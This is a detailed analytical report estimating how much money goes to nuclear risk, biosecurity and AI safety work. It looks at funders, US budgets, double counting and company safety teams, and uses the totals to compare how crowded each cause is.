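| Share that lowers the risk | Total | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.9bn | 3.1 |
| 10% | $14.8bn | 1.7 |
| All | $121.7bn | −0.2 |

If the main-purpose part is $10 billion, the highest total rises to about $129 billion. Including general diplomacy that eases tension between nuclear powers would raise it further, but nobody has estimated by how much.

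Some spending on nuclear weapons should count as reducing risk, because it pays for safety devices and better warning. Counting all of it would assume that every new missile makes war less likely. The right share between zero and 100% depends on a dispute about strategy that better budget data can't settle. As with investment in fossil fuels, any spending that raises the risk adds to the scale of the problem but isn't subtracted from the total spent on reducing it.

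## Counting biosecurity money

Much of a health ministry's work slightly reduces the risk of a pandemic, so totals for spending on biological risk depend heavily on which activities the compiler counts. 80,000 Hours gives four totals in one footnote, and the largest is at least 1,300 times the smallest.

| What the total covers | Annual spending | Who produced it | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
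| All efforts to prevent or limit outbreaks | About $130 billion | A 2024 forum study | −0.2 |
| The part that comes from philanthropy | About $1 billion | The same study | 4 |
| All spending, discounted for relevance to the worst pandemics | $1–10 billion | Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher | 4 to 2 |
| The work that seems most effective against the worst pandemics | Probably under $100 million | 80,000 Hours | Above 6 |

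The discount in the third row is for money that wouldn't help against a new engineered pathogen. 80,000 Hours gives as examples vaccines for known diseases and protection against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. The fourth row includes only a few kinds of work, such as research on the dangers of "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria that are made of mirror-image molecules and might evade immune systems.

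### How the forum study reached $1 billion

A contractor for Open Philanthropy worked on the study for about 40 hours, mostly searching the web for foundations that fund any of about 20 topics, from influenza to bioweapons. The contractor then made low and high estimates of each foundation's annual spending. The low estimates total about $780 million and the high ones $1.6 billion.

The four largest funders on the list are the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million), the Gates Foundation ($330 million), the vaccine coalition CEPI ($180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). Open Philanthropy gave about $30 million.

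For a second estimate, the author assumed that 1% of all health philanthropy goes to biosecurity, which gave $1.3 billion. Treating this as an upper bound, the author averaged it with the $780 million to get roughly $1 billion. The author was about 70% confident that the true figure lies between $500 million and $2 billion.

The figure is probably too high for a strict count of philanthropy. The author often included a foundation's whole infectious disease programme and guessed that this inflated the total by 20–30%. CEPI also receives money from governments and the Gates Foundation, so some of its $180 million isn't philanthropic and some may be counted twice.

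To estimate what the money pays for, the author divided each large funder's total equally among its focus areas. Wellcome has five, so the estimate for each is about $74 million.

| Area | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Rapid vaccine development | 309 |
| Disease surveillance | 205 |
| Research on how pathogens cause disease | 197 |
| Treatments | 142 |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 114 |
| Priorities for preventing the worst pandemics | 38 |
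| Everything else | 31 |

The assumption of equal shares is crude. Another source puts philanthropic spending on antimicrobial resistance at $200–230 million, about twice the figure in the table. Grants for AI-related biological risk come to only $1.5 million, partly because the author expected most of that work to appear under AI safety.

The author calculated the $38 million by adding up the biosecurity grants of funders close to effective altruism and assuming that all of that money is for preventing the worst pandemics. A reader asked whether these funders therefore provide more than 80% of philanthropic money for such work, and the author agreed. But the method almost guarantees that answer, because it defines the work by who pays for it. The author's searches for other donors to technologies such as germ-killing ultraviolet light are better evidence, and they found very few.

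The author also guessed that governments provide most of the money aimed specifically at the worst pandemics. If so, total funding from all sources is above $75 million, which is consistent with the 80,000 Hours figure of under $100 million. Neither figure comes from a count of government programmes.

### The errors readers found

One reader noticed that the author had forgotten to divide each funder's total by its number of focus areas, so a funder with five areas had five times as much influence on the breakdown as it should have. The correction changed the shares only modestly, but it lowered the estimate for antimicrobial resistance from about $140 million to $114 million, which is further from the outside figure.

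Another reader found a larger error. The author had put US government spending at $88.2 billion a year, but the White House had requested that amount to spend over five years. The reader suggested using an estimate from the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, which put actual US spending at about $24 billion in 2023. Using that estimate reduced the US share of government biosecurity spending from about 90% to 25%.

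The mistake also affected the worldwide total. The study's author estimated that all governments together spend $100 billion by assuming they spend about 1% of their health budgets on biosecurity, and chose 1% partly because of the wrong US figure. After the correction, the author called $100 billion an upper bound and said the true figure might be half as much or less. Halving it would bring the total for all payers down to about $80 billion, but 80,000 Hours still gives $130 billion.

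The $1.3 billion cross-check on philanthropy used the same 1%. At 0.5%, it would give $650 million, which is less than the lowest total from the list of foundations. The two methods would no longer agree, so the $1 billion figure depends on the list alone.

### Lewis's discounted estimate

The $1–10 billion range doesn't match Lewis's own report, 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, which dates from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Lewis wrote there that spending was in the billions, and that a rough adjustment for quality reduced it to about $1 billion. 80,000 Hours' current profile, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, also attributes the $1 billion figure to Lewis. A reader who finds both figures might mistake them for independent estimates.

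Lewis was interested in disasters that could threaten civilisation, and suggested a death toll of 10% of humanity as a rough threshold. People spend most of the $1 billion for other reasons, but it also reduces this risk. Disease surveillance, for example, can detect both small and large outbreaks. As with the discounted nuclear figure, nobody has published the weights. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* also says that existing resources don't prioritise catastrophic scenarios. This supports applying some discount but doesn't show how large it should be.

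Dividing Lewis's $1 billion by $130 billion would give a misleading figure of 0.8% for the relevant share of biosecurity money, because Lewis started from a much smaller total. The report puts planned US spending for 2019 at about $3 billion, with $1.6 billion for biosecurity and $1.6 billion for pandemic preparedness. The current profile gives $17 billion for US biodefence in the same year, more than five times as much. The compilers of the two figures included different programmes.

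### US budgets

US biodefence spending is spread across many agencies, whose missions Leader's Edge (2025) describes as overlapping. The best starting point for main-purpose spending is the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), a report by the US health department's emergency preparedness agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). The report covers vaccines, drugs and tests for civilian use, and counts $6.7 billion for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. The last two rows below add spending it leaves out.

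| Programme | Fiscal 2025, $ million |
|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 2,852 |
| BARDA, which pays companies to develop countermeasures | 2,148 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 440 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 261 |
| Rest of ASPR, including hospital preparedness | 507 |
| Two Pentagon development budgets | 523 |
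| **Total** | **7,711** |

The Pentagon row adds $290 million from HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program*, a budget listing, to the $233 million HigherGov lists for advanced development. Both budgets include chemical defence. The health department's money also pays for chemical, radiological and nuclear countermeasures, and some of ASPR's goes to ordinary disasters. The NIH figure is too high by ASPR's account, because the institute that does most of the research has changed its priorities. According to Infection Control Today (2026), about $2.2 billion of that institute's $6.6 billion budget funds work on biodefence and emerging diseases.

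Some of this money is easy to count twice. ASPR's *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026) shows $3.6 billion for fiscal 2025, but $3.1 billion of that is already in the BARDA and stockpile rows.

The multiyear budget also contains a much larger figure, $66.9 billion over five years. It combines two years of actual or proposed budgets with three years of what the agencies think they need, regardless of competing priorities, so it isn't a measure of spending. It averages $13.4 billion a year, twice what Congress provided in 2025.

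The current 80,000 Hours profile gives a wider count of US biodefence spending, $27 billion in 2026, which is 3.5 times the total in the table. Some of the difference probably pays for broader public health work. The profile also recommends the Council on Strategic Risks' budget tracker, which is meant to show total biodefence investment across the federal budget (Regan, 2023, *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown*).

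### The budget changes of 2025 and 2026

The White House proposed much larger cuts in 2025 than those that followed. Its request for fiscal 2026, quoted in Pandora Report (2025), would have ended the CDC's Global Health Center and its public health preparedness programme, on the grounds that states could handle preparedness better. But ASPR's July 2026 report still describes the Global Health Center's work. The request included $2.5 billion for BARDA and the stockpile, but they received $3.2 billion. ASPR's whole budget rose by 1.6%, to $3.69 billion.

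The Congressional Research Service (2024) estimates the CDC's fiscal 2026 budget at $16.3 billion, including money that doesn't need annual approval. That is 2.7% less than the year before. Most of the budget has little to do with pandemics.

ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* proposes a cut of $355 million, or about 10%. BARDA's main budget would fall by $396 million, although about $105 million of that is staff costs moving to another line. The programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies would lose all $240 million of its funding.

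One budget line, "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense", would rise from $10 million to $327 million. The increase is for making medicines and their ingredients in the United States. That might help in a pandemic, but the stated aim is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The proposed cut to the rest of ASPR is about $670 million, or 18%.

The request for the CDC's core programmes is $5.5 billion, compared with about $9.2 billion in 2024. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that several programmes would move to other agencies, so a researcher who looked only at the CDC would count those moves as cuts.

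None of this has much effect on a neglectedness score, because a 10% cut raises the score by about 0.1 points. Changes in how the money is spent may matter more. The NIH's infectious disease institute has replaced its three main areas, one of which was biodefence and pandemic preparedness, with two broader ones. Infection Control Today cites a report in *Nature* that staff were told to remove biodefence from the institute's website. The institute's budget could stay the same while much less of it went to preparing for pandemics.

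### International bodies and other governments

The philanthropic figure already includes CEPI's $180 million. Strictly speaking, the part that governments provide should move to main-purpose spending, which would leave the main-purpose total unchanged.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, gives grants to help poorer countries prepare for outbreaks. It belongs in main-purpose spending, but governments provide much of its money, so a researcher should count either their contributions or the fund's grants, not both. The total below includes no figure for the fund.

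The support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had about three full-time staff when Lewis wrote, and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. The treaty's 2018 meeting ended a day early because it ran out of money. Any plausible figure for the unit would be too small to change a rounded total of biosecurity spending, but it illustrates how little goes to preventing attacks compared with treating their victims. FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* describes an analysis which found that only 2% of more than $36 billion in US biodefence funding went to stopping other countries and terrorists from getting or using biological weapons.

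Spending by other governments is the largest gap in this count. The United States spent roughly $24 billion in 2023, between a quarter and a half of the $50–100 billion in the forum study for all governments. If the US share of main-purpose spending is the same, the $7.7 billion above implies $16–32 billion worldwide. That is probably too high, since few countries develop and stockpile countermeasures on the American scale.

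| Spending boundary | Annual total | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | About $1 billion, possibly $0.5–2 billion | 4 |
| Main-purpose | About $8.7 billion counted, possibly $33 billion in all | 2.1, possibly 1 |
| Contributing | $80–130 billion, possibly much more | 0.2 to −0.2 |

The contributing total could be much higher if it included spending on malaria, tuberculosis and general public health, which the forum study tried to leave out. The study puts world health spending at about $10 trillion a year. Counting even 5% of that as protection against pandemics would give $500 billion.

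### Surveillance and drug resistance

Routine disease surveillance is contributing spending when its main purpose is to manage ordinary illness. A system that sequences wastewater to find unknown pathogens is main-purpose spending. Many programmes both manage ordinary illness and look for new threats. The CDC, for example, monitors respiratory viruses all year for changes in seasonal flu and for new strains that could cause a pandemic. The forum study found that the same models, databases and sequencing tools serve both aims, and it couldn't separate the costs.

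Whether to count spending on antimicrobial resistance, the spread of microbes that drugs no longer kill, depends on which harms the comparison covers. Lewis excludes it, citing a worst-case model in which resistance kills 100 million people over 35 years. That would be terrible, but humanity lived without antibiotics for most of its history. Other experts disagree. One argument is that resistance would make a flu pandemic deadlier, because many flu victims die of bacterial infections that follow the virus.

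ASPR, by contrast, ranks antimicrobial resistance alongside emerging respiratory diseases as its highest priority, so a count based on its budget includes money that Lewis would leave out. That money belongs in the total if the harm being counted is any large loss of life from infection, but most of it should get a low weight if the harm is the collapse of civilisation.

### Known diseases and anthrax

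Spending on vaccines for known diseases is harder to dismiss than the 80,000 Hours footnote suggests. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so a government that stockpiles the vaccine is mainly preparing for an attack or a laboratory accident. Scientists have already made horsepox, a closely related virus, from scratch. ASPR estimates that smallpox countermeasures need $2.26 billion over five years, which counts as main-purpose spending even though the disease is old.

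Research on a known virus can also prepare for unknown ones. The NIH's "prototype pathogen" programme studies selected viruses from dangerous families so that scientists can develop a vaccine faster if a related virus appears. Routine childhood vaccination is not meant to prepare for unknown viruses, so money spent on it counts, at most, as contributing spending.

Spending on anthrax is the standard example of biosecurity money that does nothing about the worst pandemics. One anthrax attack can kill many people, but the victims don't infect anyone else. Money for anthrax vaccine stockpiles is therefore main-purpose spending if the cause is biological attacks in general, but irrelevant if the cause is pandemics.

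The example explains little of the discount, at least in current US budgets. ASPR's five-year need is $1.40 billion for anthrax and $357 million for botulism, neither of which spreads between people. Together they make up 2.6% of the $66.9 billion. Even if Congress met both needs in full and held the overall budget at the level proposed for 2026, they would take only about 5% of it. Most of the reduction from $130 billion to $1–10 billion must therefore come from judgements about other work, such as surveillance and vaccine research.

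### Laboratory safety and dangerous research

Laboratory safety prevents pandemics directly. The last person to die of smallpox caught it after a leak from a British laboratory in 1978, and an unusual flu strain that spread in 1977 may have come from a faulty vaccine trial. But most safety spending is part of the cost of running laboratories. The full cost of an inspection programme is easy to count. For a new high-security laboratory, it makes more sense to count only the extra cost of containment, as with the isolation wards in the earlier hospital example. Even that extra spending may not lower the overall risk if the laboratory exists to do dangerous experiments that nobody would otherwise attempt.

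Research on pathogens can raise the risk. The NIH funded experiments that made a bird flu virus able to spread between mammals, and later paused such work. The results may help scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, but they could also help someone build one. State weapons programmes are a clearer case of spending that raises risk. A defector from the Soviet programme claimed that it spent $1 billion on research and development in 1990, almost two decades after the country signed the treaty banning such weapons.

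Like investment in fossil fuels, this money belongs under scale, but it is harder to separate out. A single grant can both reduce and increase risk, and budgets rarely show which experiments a grant paid for. The forum study's author, who has no technical background in the life sciences, included such research generously. It accounts for $197 million, or 19%, of philanthropic spending in the corrected breakdown. Leaving all of it out would raise the philanthropic crowdedness score by only about 0.2 points.

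## Counting AI safety money

Donors roughly tripled their commitments to AI safety between 2025 and 2026, so a total for this cause means little without a year attached.

| Spending boundary | 2025 | 2026 | Crowdedness score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | About $0.5 billion, possibly $0.4–0.55 billion | About $1.5 billion, possibly $1.3–1.8 billion | 3.6 |
| Main-purpose | About $0.95 billion, possibly $0.6–1.6 billion | About $2.1 billion, possibly $1.6–3.2 billion | 3.4 |
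| Contributing | No standard total | No standard total | Unknown |

The philanthropic row is the most reliable because one funder provides most of the money and publishes its own figures. The second row adds spending by governments and companies, and those figures are partly guesswork.

### Grants and plans, funder by funder

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in this count. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Figures for the other funders are less precise.

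| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 | Grants already committed, plus a forecast for the rest of the year |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First-half total, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A guess, from $130 million of grants nearing approval |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A plan, and an upper limit |
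| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 29 | 25 | A plan, reduced to the share for AI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | A plan for its first grant round |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | An estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | Money raised over three years, averaged |
| Manifund, BlueDot Impact and Long-Term Future Fund | 9 | 13 | Plans and past giving |
| **Sum before corrections** | **499** | **1,788** | |

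Longview's 2026 figure is the least certain of the large entries. Its running total for AI risk rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. The 2026 figure doubles that increase, which assumes the total grows as much in the second half of the year as in the first. A single very large gift could make that assumption wrong.

Its 2025 entry is probably too high. Longview directed over $60 million that year, more than twice as much as in 2024. If all the money from both years had gone to AI, it would account for nearly all of the $89 million, although Longview has existed since 2018. More likely, the $60 million includes grants for nuclear and biological risk. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts the 2025 figure at over $50 million and describes the supported projects as work on catastrophic and existential risks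 in general.

Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, also supports animal welfare and democracy, so not all of its $100 million counts as AI safety money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) divides the fund's $34.33 million by cause, with about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity. The fund itself reports a total of $34.92 million in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). It plans to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, and the table assumes the same share for AI as in 2025.

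Some money appears in two rows. Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and Dustin Moskovitz (the main donor behind Coefficient Giving) are all funding Lightcone Commons. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot. Removing Lightcone Commons and the three funds in the last row excludes slightly too much, since they also have their own donors, but it lowers the sums only to $490 million and $1,755 million.

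The biggest entry could contain a larger overlap. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* puts Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants in 2026 at about $1 billion from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, plus more from dozens of other funders. If a published total includes those funders' money, adding their own totals counts it twice. The $1,000 million in the table should avoid this, because it is no more than Good Ventures alone was expected to provide.

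The low estimate for 2026 leaves out most of the extrapolation. It keeps Coefficient Giving's $1 billion but includes only the $177 million that Longview had directed by June, half of the amount Macroscopic planned, and a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million. Adding cautious figures for the smaller funders brings the total to about $1.3 billion.

### Commitments that cover several years

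Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it commits the money, and many of its recent grants cover more than one year. It renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. The funder's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

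The effect on annual totals can be large when commitments are growing this fast. Suppose that grantees receive half of each commitment in the year of the decision and half in the next. Then

payments in 2025 = ($168m + $351m) / 2 = about $260m

payments in 2026 = ($351m + $1,000m) / 2 = about $676m

On that assumption, the philanthropic total for 2026 falls from $1.5 billion to about $1.2 billion, even if every other funder pays immediately. The $7 billion figure for foundations' climate funding mostly counts payments, so $1.2 billion is the better comparison. The $2 trillion climate total counts commitments.

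Coefficient Giving's overall budget may also reflect a gap between commitments and payments. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected it to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), and about $1 billion of that is for global health charities. Adding over $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity brings the total above $2 billion, before any grants for farm animals or scientific research. The difference might come from loose rounding, or the $2 billion might cover payments while the AI figure covers commitments. Either way, the $2 billion is not an AI safety budget, although it appears in an article about AI safety funding.

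### Donations about AI that aren't for AI safety

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost none of it was for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American community groups. Counting the money as AI safety spending based on the donor's name alone would have wrongly added 8% to the 2025 total.

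The same mistake would be much bigger in 2026. The foundation approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. But its programmes include medical research and the effects of AI on jobs. The relevant programme is "AI resilience". Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more than $130 million in grants for this programme that the foundation was working to finalise.

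Other foundations are entering the field with broader aims. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, has pledged $500 million over five years to give civil society more influence over how AI changes American life (Almeida, 2026). Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, or about 7% of the philanthropic total for 2026. Some of this money may well reduce the risks compared here, but until the coalition publishes its grants, it's safer to leave the pledge out and record it as unknown.

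*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a much stricter definition than the one behind the $0.5 billion, and its 2025 baseline for "strict" AI safety is $0.22 billion. Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that, and would have paid out more under the two-year assumption above, so the strict figure must exclude some of the security or fieldbuilding work. Both figures are usable, but a comparison based on $0.22 billion needs equally strict totals for the other causes. The nuclear total, for example, would have to exclude most training programmes for analysts.

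### Grants that belong to two causes

The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme has four parts: preventing engineered pandemics, defending computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. The first part reduces biological risk whether or not an attacker uses AI. Zaremba favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. A biosecurity funder with no interest in AI might support the same projects.

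The foundation hasn't published the split, but if it divided $130 million equally, each part would receive $32.5 million.

| What the researcher is counting | $ million |
|---|---|
| AI risk, model safety only | 32.5 |
| AI risk, including AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks | 97.5 |
| Biological risk | 32.5 |
| AI and biological risk combined, each dollar once | 97.5 |

The first row suits somebody worried only about losing control of AI systems, and the second suits somebody who counts AI-assisted attacks among the harms of AI. Adding the second and third rows would give $130 million, which counts the pandemic money twice. The error would be easy to miss because the whole programme's budget in this example is also $130 million. Grants for cyber defence don't risk double counting, since cyber risk isn't one of the four causes, but they belong in the AI total only if they are meant to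 guard against what AI makes possible.

The forum study of biosecurity philanthropy assumed that most grants for AI-related biological risk would be counted under AI safety. If the compiler of an AI safety total leaves them out as biosecurity spending, neither total includes them.

Classifying grants instead of organisations helps keep AI and biosecurity money separate. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises officials on both subjects. The grant pays for polling and press work to defend Britain's position on AI safety, so it belongs under AI. A compiler who split all of the think tank's funding between the two subjects might count half of the grant as biosecurity spending. Coefficient Giving makes classification easier by reporting its biosecurity grants separately. They totalled $65 million in 2025.

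Shared grants can also have mixed funders. The AI Safety Fund contains money from both AI companies and donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million. One of them, the California Institute of Technology, is using AI to detect dangerous proteins. The whole fund belongs in main-purpose spending, but only the donors' part is philanthropic.

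### From $9 million to $1.5 billion

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. Later figures are much higher, and the growth is far too large to come only from slight differences in what the figures cover.

| Year | $ million | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | The whole field, as then estimated |
| 2019 | 40 | Donors associated with effective altruism |
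| 2022 | 200–300 | Those donors, plus company safety teams |
| 2025 | About 500 | Donors only |
| 2026 | About 1,500 | Donors only, including plans |

From the first row to the last, spending grew about 167-fold in nine years, or 77% a year. At that rate, a two-year-old figure is less than a third of the current one. The crowdedness score fell by 4.5 points over the period, from 8.1 to 3.6, which is more than the four-point difference 80,000 Hours wants before it trusts a ranking. Comparing an old AI total with a new total for another cause could therefore be enough to reverse a conclusion.

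Even the 2017 starting point depends on what counts as AI safety spending. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded $30 million to OpenAI that year. The grant is more than three times the estimate for the whole field, so the estimate can't have included all of it.

Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy had given the field a total of $330 million by 2023. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million.

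Stale figures have misled people who follow the subject closely. In a 2023 online discussion about whether AI safety was still neglected, one participant started from a 2020 estimate by 80,000 Hours of tens of millions of dollars a year. Another added up grants and company teams for 2022 and got at least $200 million. A Coefficient Giving employee argued for also including part of the money spent on building the wider community of people concerned with long-term risks, since many of them go on to work on AI. The employee counted 75% of the funder's $155 million in grants for AI safety and community-building, a share they admitted choosing on a whim. That gave about $115 million from this one funder, compared with $65 million in the earlier sum.

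The 2022 figures also include money that grantees may not have kept. The FTX Future Fund gave away between $32 million and $100 million for AI safety that year, depending on the estimate, before FTX collapsed. Many recipients of later grants had to return them.

Forecasts of future giving are even larger but much less certain. Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at $370 billion. Paying out 10% of that would provide $37 billion a year for all kinds of charity. PierreChuzeville narrows the forecast to strict AI safety and estimates $6.84 billion for 2028 in the base case, of which the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion. The model depends on private valuations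 and on when owners can sell their shares, so these forecasts don't belong in a total of current spending.

### Governments

Government programmes add less than donors do. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, says its funding is about £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received about $10 million from Congress in 2024. ARIA, a British research agency, set aside £59 million over several years for a programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, which is perhaps $20 million a year.

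The EU AI Office's spending is harder to count because the office both enforces the EU's AI law and promotes the use of AI. Only part of its budget is for reducing severe risks, and $20–50 million is a guess at that part. Together these come to about $150 million a year. This report uses a range of $100–300 million to allow for other countries and for budgets that have changed since. China's spending is unknown.

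Research councils also fund AI safety research, but only part of the money they announce should be counted. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy and is already in the philanthropic total. Britain's main research funder announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI in 2022. Trustworthy AI was one of several topics, along with health, farming, defence and the creative industries, so most of that money fails the main-purpose test.

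Budgets may overstate what these bodies can do. In the interview that TNW covers, Berger told the news site Semafor that the British and American institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

### Safety teams inside AI companies

AI companies rarely say what they spend on safety. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes only that companies are investing "substantial resources" in it. Estimates usually multiply the number of safety staff by the cost of employing each one.

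One estimate of safety spending at four companies in 2023 multiplied the number of safety staff by the cost per person. The staff numbers were guesses: 5–20 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 10–40 at Anthropic, and 5–15 at the start-up Conjecture. The cost per person was $300,000–600,000, which is typical salaries doubled to cover offices, taxes, equipment and computing. The doubling was based on two safety charities' tax returns, which showed total costs of 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. The resulting total was about $32 million, with a range of $19–54 million.

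The teams have grown since then, and so has the cost of the experiments. If 200–500 people worked on safety inside AI companies in 2025, at $0.6–1.5 million each, the total was between $120 million and $750 million. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is $300 million. With 50% growth, the total for 2026 would be $450 million, with a range of about $180 million to $1.1 billion. The headcounts and the growth rate are guesses.

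Computing could push the true figure above the range. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing and gives its safety researchers 1% of it adds $100 million to safety spending, as much as 100 well-paid employees would cost. Computing is also hard to value. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service. The credits cost the company less than their list price, and very little if the machines would otherwise be idle.

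### A check against headcount

A 2025 count found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety. The main-purpose total of $0.95 billion comes to about $860,000 per person, which is a lot for a field that includes many small charities and students.

Part of the gap comes from commitments that grantees will spend later. Some of the money also pays for conferences, training courses and computing, and the count certainly missed people. But if 350 of the 1,100 worked in companies at the middle cost used above, about $0.86 million each, and the other 750 cost $400,000 each, the total would be only about $600 million, at the bottom of the range for 2025. So the central estimate for that year is more likely to be too high than too low. The check can show only the likely direction of the error, because its total changes in proportion to the assumed cost per person.

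### What a contributing total would include

Nobody publishes a figure for AI safety spending that is comparable to the totals for climate finance. People who compile climate totals can count solar farms and multiply by their price, but most spending that makes AI safer is part of the cost of developing and running AI products. A total as broad as those for climate finance would have to include at least the following.

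| Spending | Main reason for it | How it may also reduce severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Keeping rivals from copying a valuable model | Criminals and hostile states can't run a stolen model with its safeguards removed |
| Content moderation | Avoiding scandals and lawsuits | The same filters can block requests for help with weapons |
| Legal compliance | Obeying the law | Some laws require companies to test for serious dangers |
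| Reliability testing | Selling software that customers can depend on | Testers find some cases in which a model ignores its instructions |
| University research on robust or explainable AI | Advancing computer science | Some of the methods also work on more dangerous systems |

Each row needs a weight as well as a budget, and the weights are very uncertain. An estimate of 2023 spending on academic research alone ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, a factor of nearly 300. The low end counted only academics with ties to effective altruism, while the high end also counted others whose work was relevant.

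A broad estimate of AI safety spending could also include the time customers spend checking AI output. Climate finance totals offer a precedent for counting users' spending, since they include households' solar panels and electric cars. No one has measured how much of customers' checking reduces risks more serious than ordinary mistakes.

### Training that makes models both safer and more useful

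Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant, can make the model both safer and more commercially useful. People compare the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. This teaches the model to follow instructions, which customers pay for, and can also teach it to refuse to help with a weapon.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on such training, and that training for usefulness alone would have cost $85 million. The assignment rules for mixed expenses give these results:

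| Rule | Counted as AI safety |
|---|---|
| All of it | $100 million |
| None unless risk reduction is the main purpose | $0 |
| A fixed share (here 40%) | $40 million |
| Only the extra cost | $15 million |

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the early work on the method, partly as a step towards aligning more powerful systems, so spending on it counted as safety spending under the main-purpose rule. Once the method became an ordinary part of making a product, spending on it no longer counted. A researcher who applies the rule consistently will therefore record a fall in safety spending just as companies adopt a safety technique most widely.

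Counting only the extra cost works better here in principle, but it is hard to specify what the company would have done without the safety work. The same people often judge answers for both helpfulness and safety in one sitting. A company might also be unable to sell the model without the safety part, in which case it would have paid the extra $15 million for commercial reasons anyway.

Some people think part of this work raises the risk. Campos and Schiff describe a long-running worry that safety research can also speed up AI progress, an effect called "capabilities externalities". Their main example is the $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped the company succeed and so accelerated the technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money from others or slightly earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach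 to safety. Campos and Schiff think such disputes are hard to settle because both sides rely on guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

A spending total classifies grants by their purpose. The grant was meant to reduce risk, so it counts as philanthropic spending even if it backfired. Any acceleration it caused increases the scale of the problem. The grant's effect also matters when a donor estimates solvability, because another dollar spent the same way may do less good than its stated purpose implies.

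### Spending on AI development

Four companies plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, about 350 times the main-purpose total for AI safety. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion, Alphabet for up to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion and Meta for up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026).

The $740 billion is a rough measure of spending on AI development. It includes warehouses and data centres for ordinary computing, and it leaves out salaries. Adding what Anthropic and OpenAI pay to rent computers from these companies would count some of the same machines twice. As with spending on fossil fuels, this money shouldn't be subtracted from the safety total, though it may well make the problem larger.

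It does show how sensitive a contributing total would be. If some share of an amount this size went to work that also lowers severe risks, the total for 2026 would be

contributing spending = $2.1bn + share × $740bn

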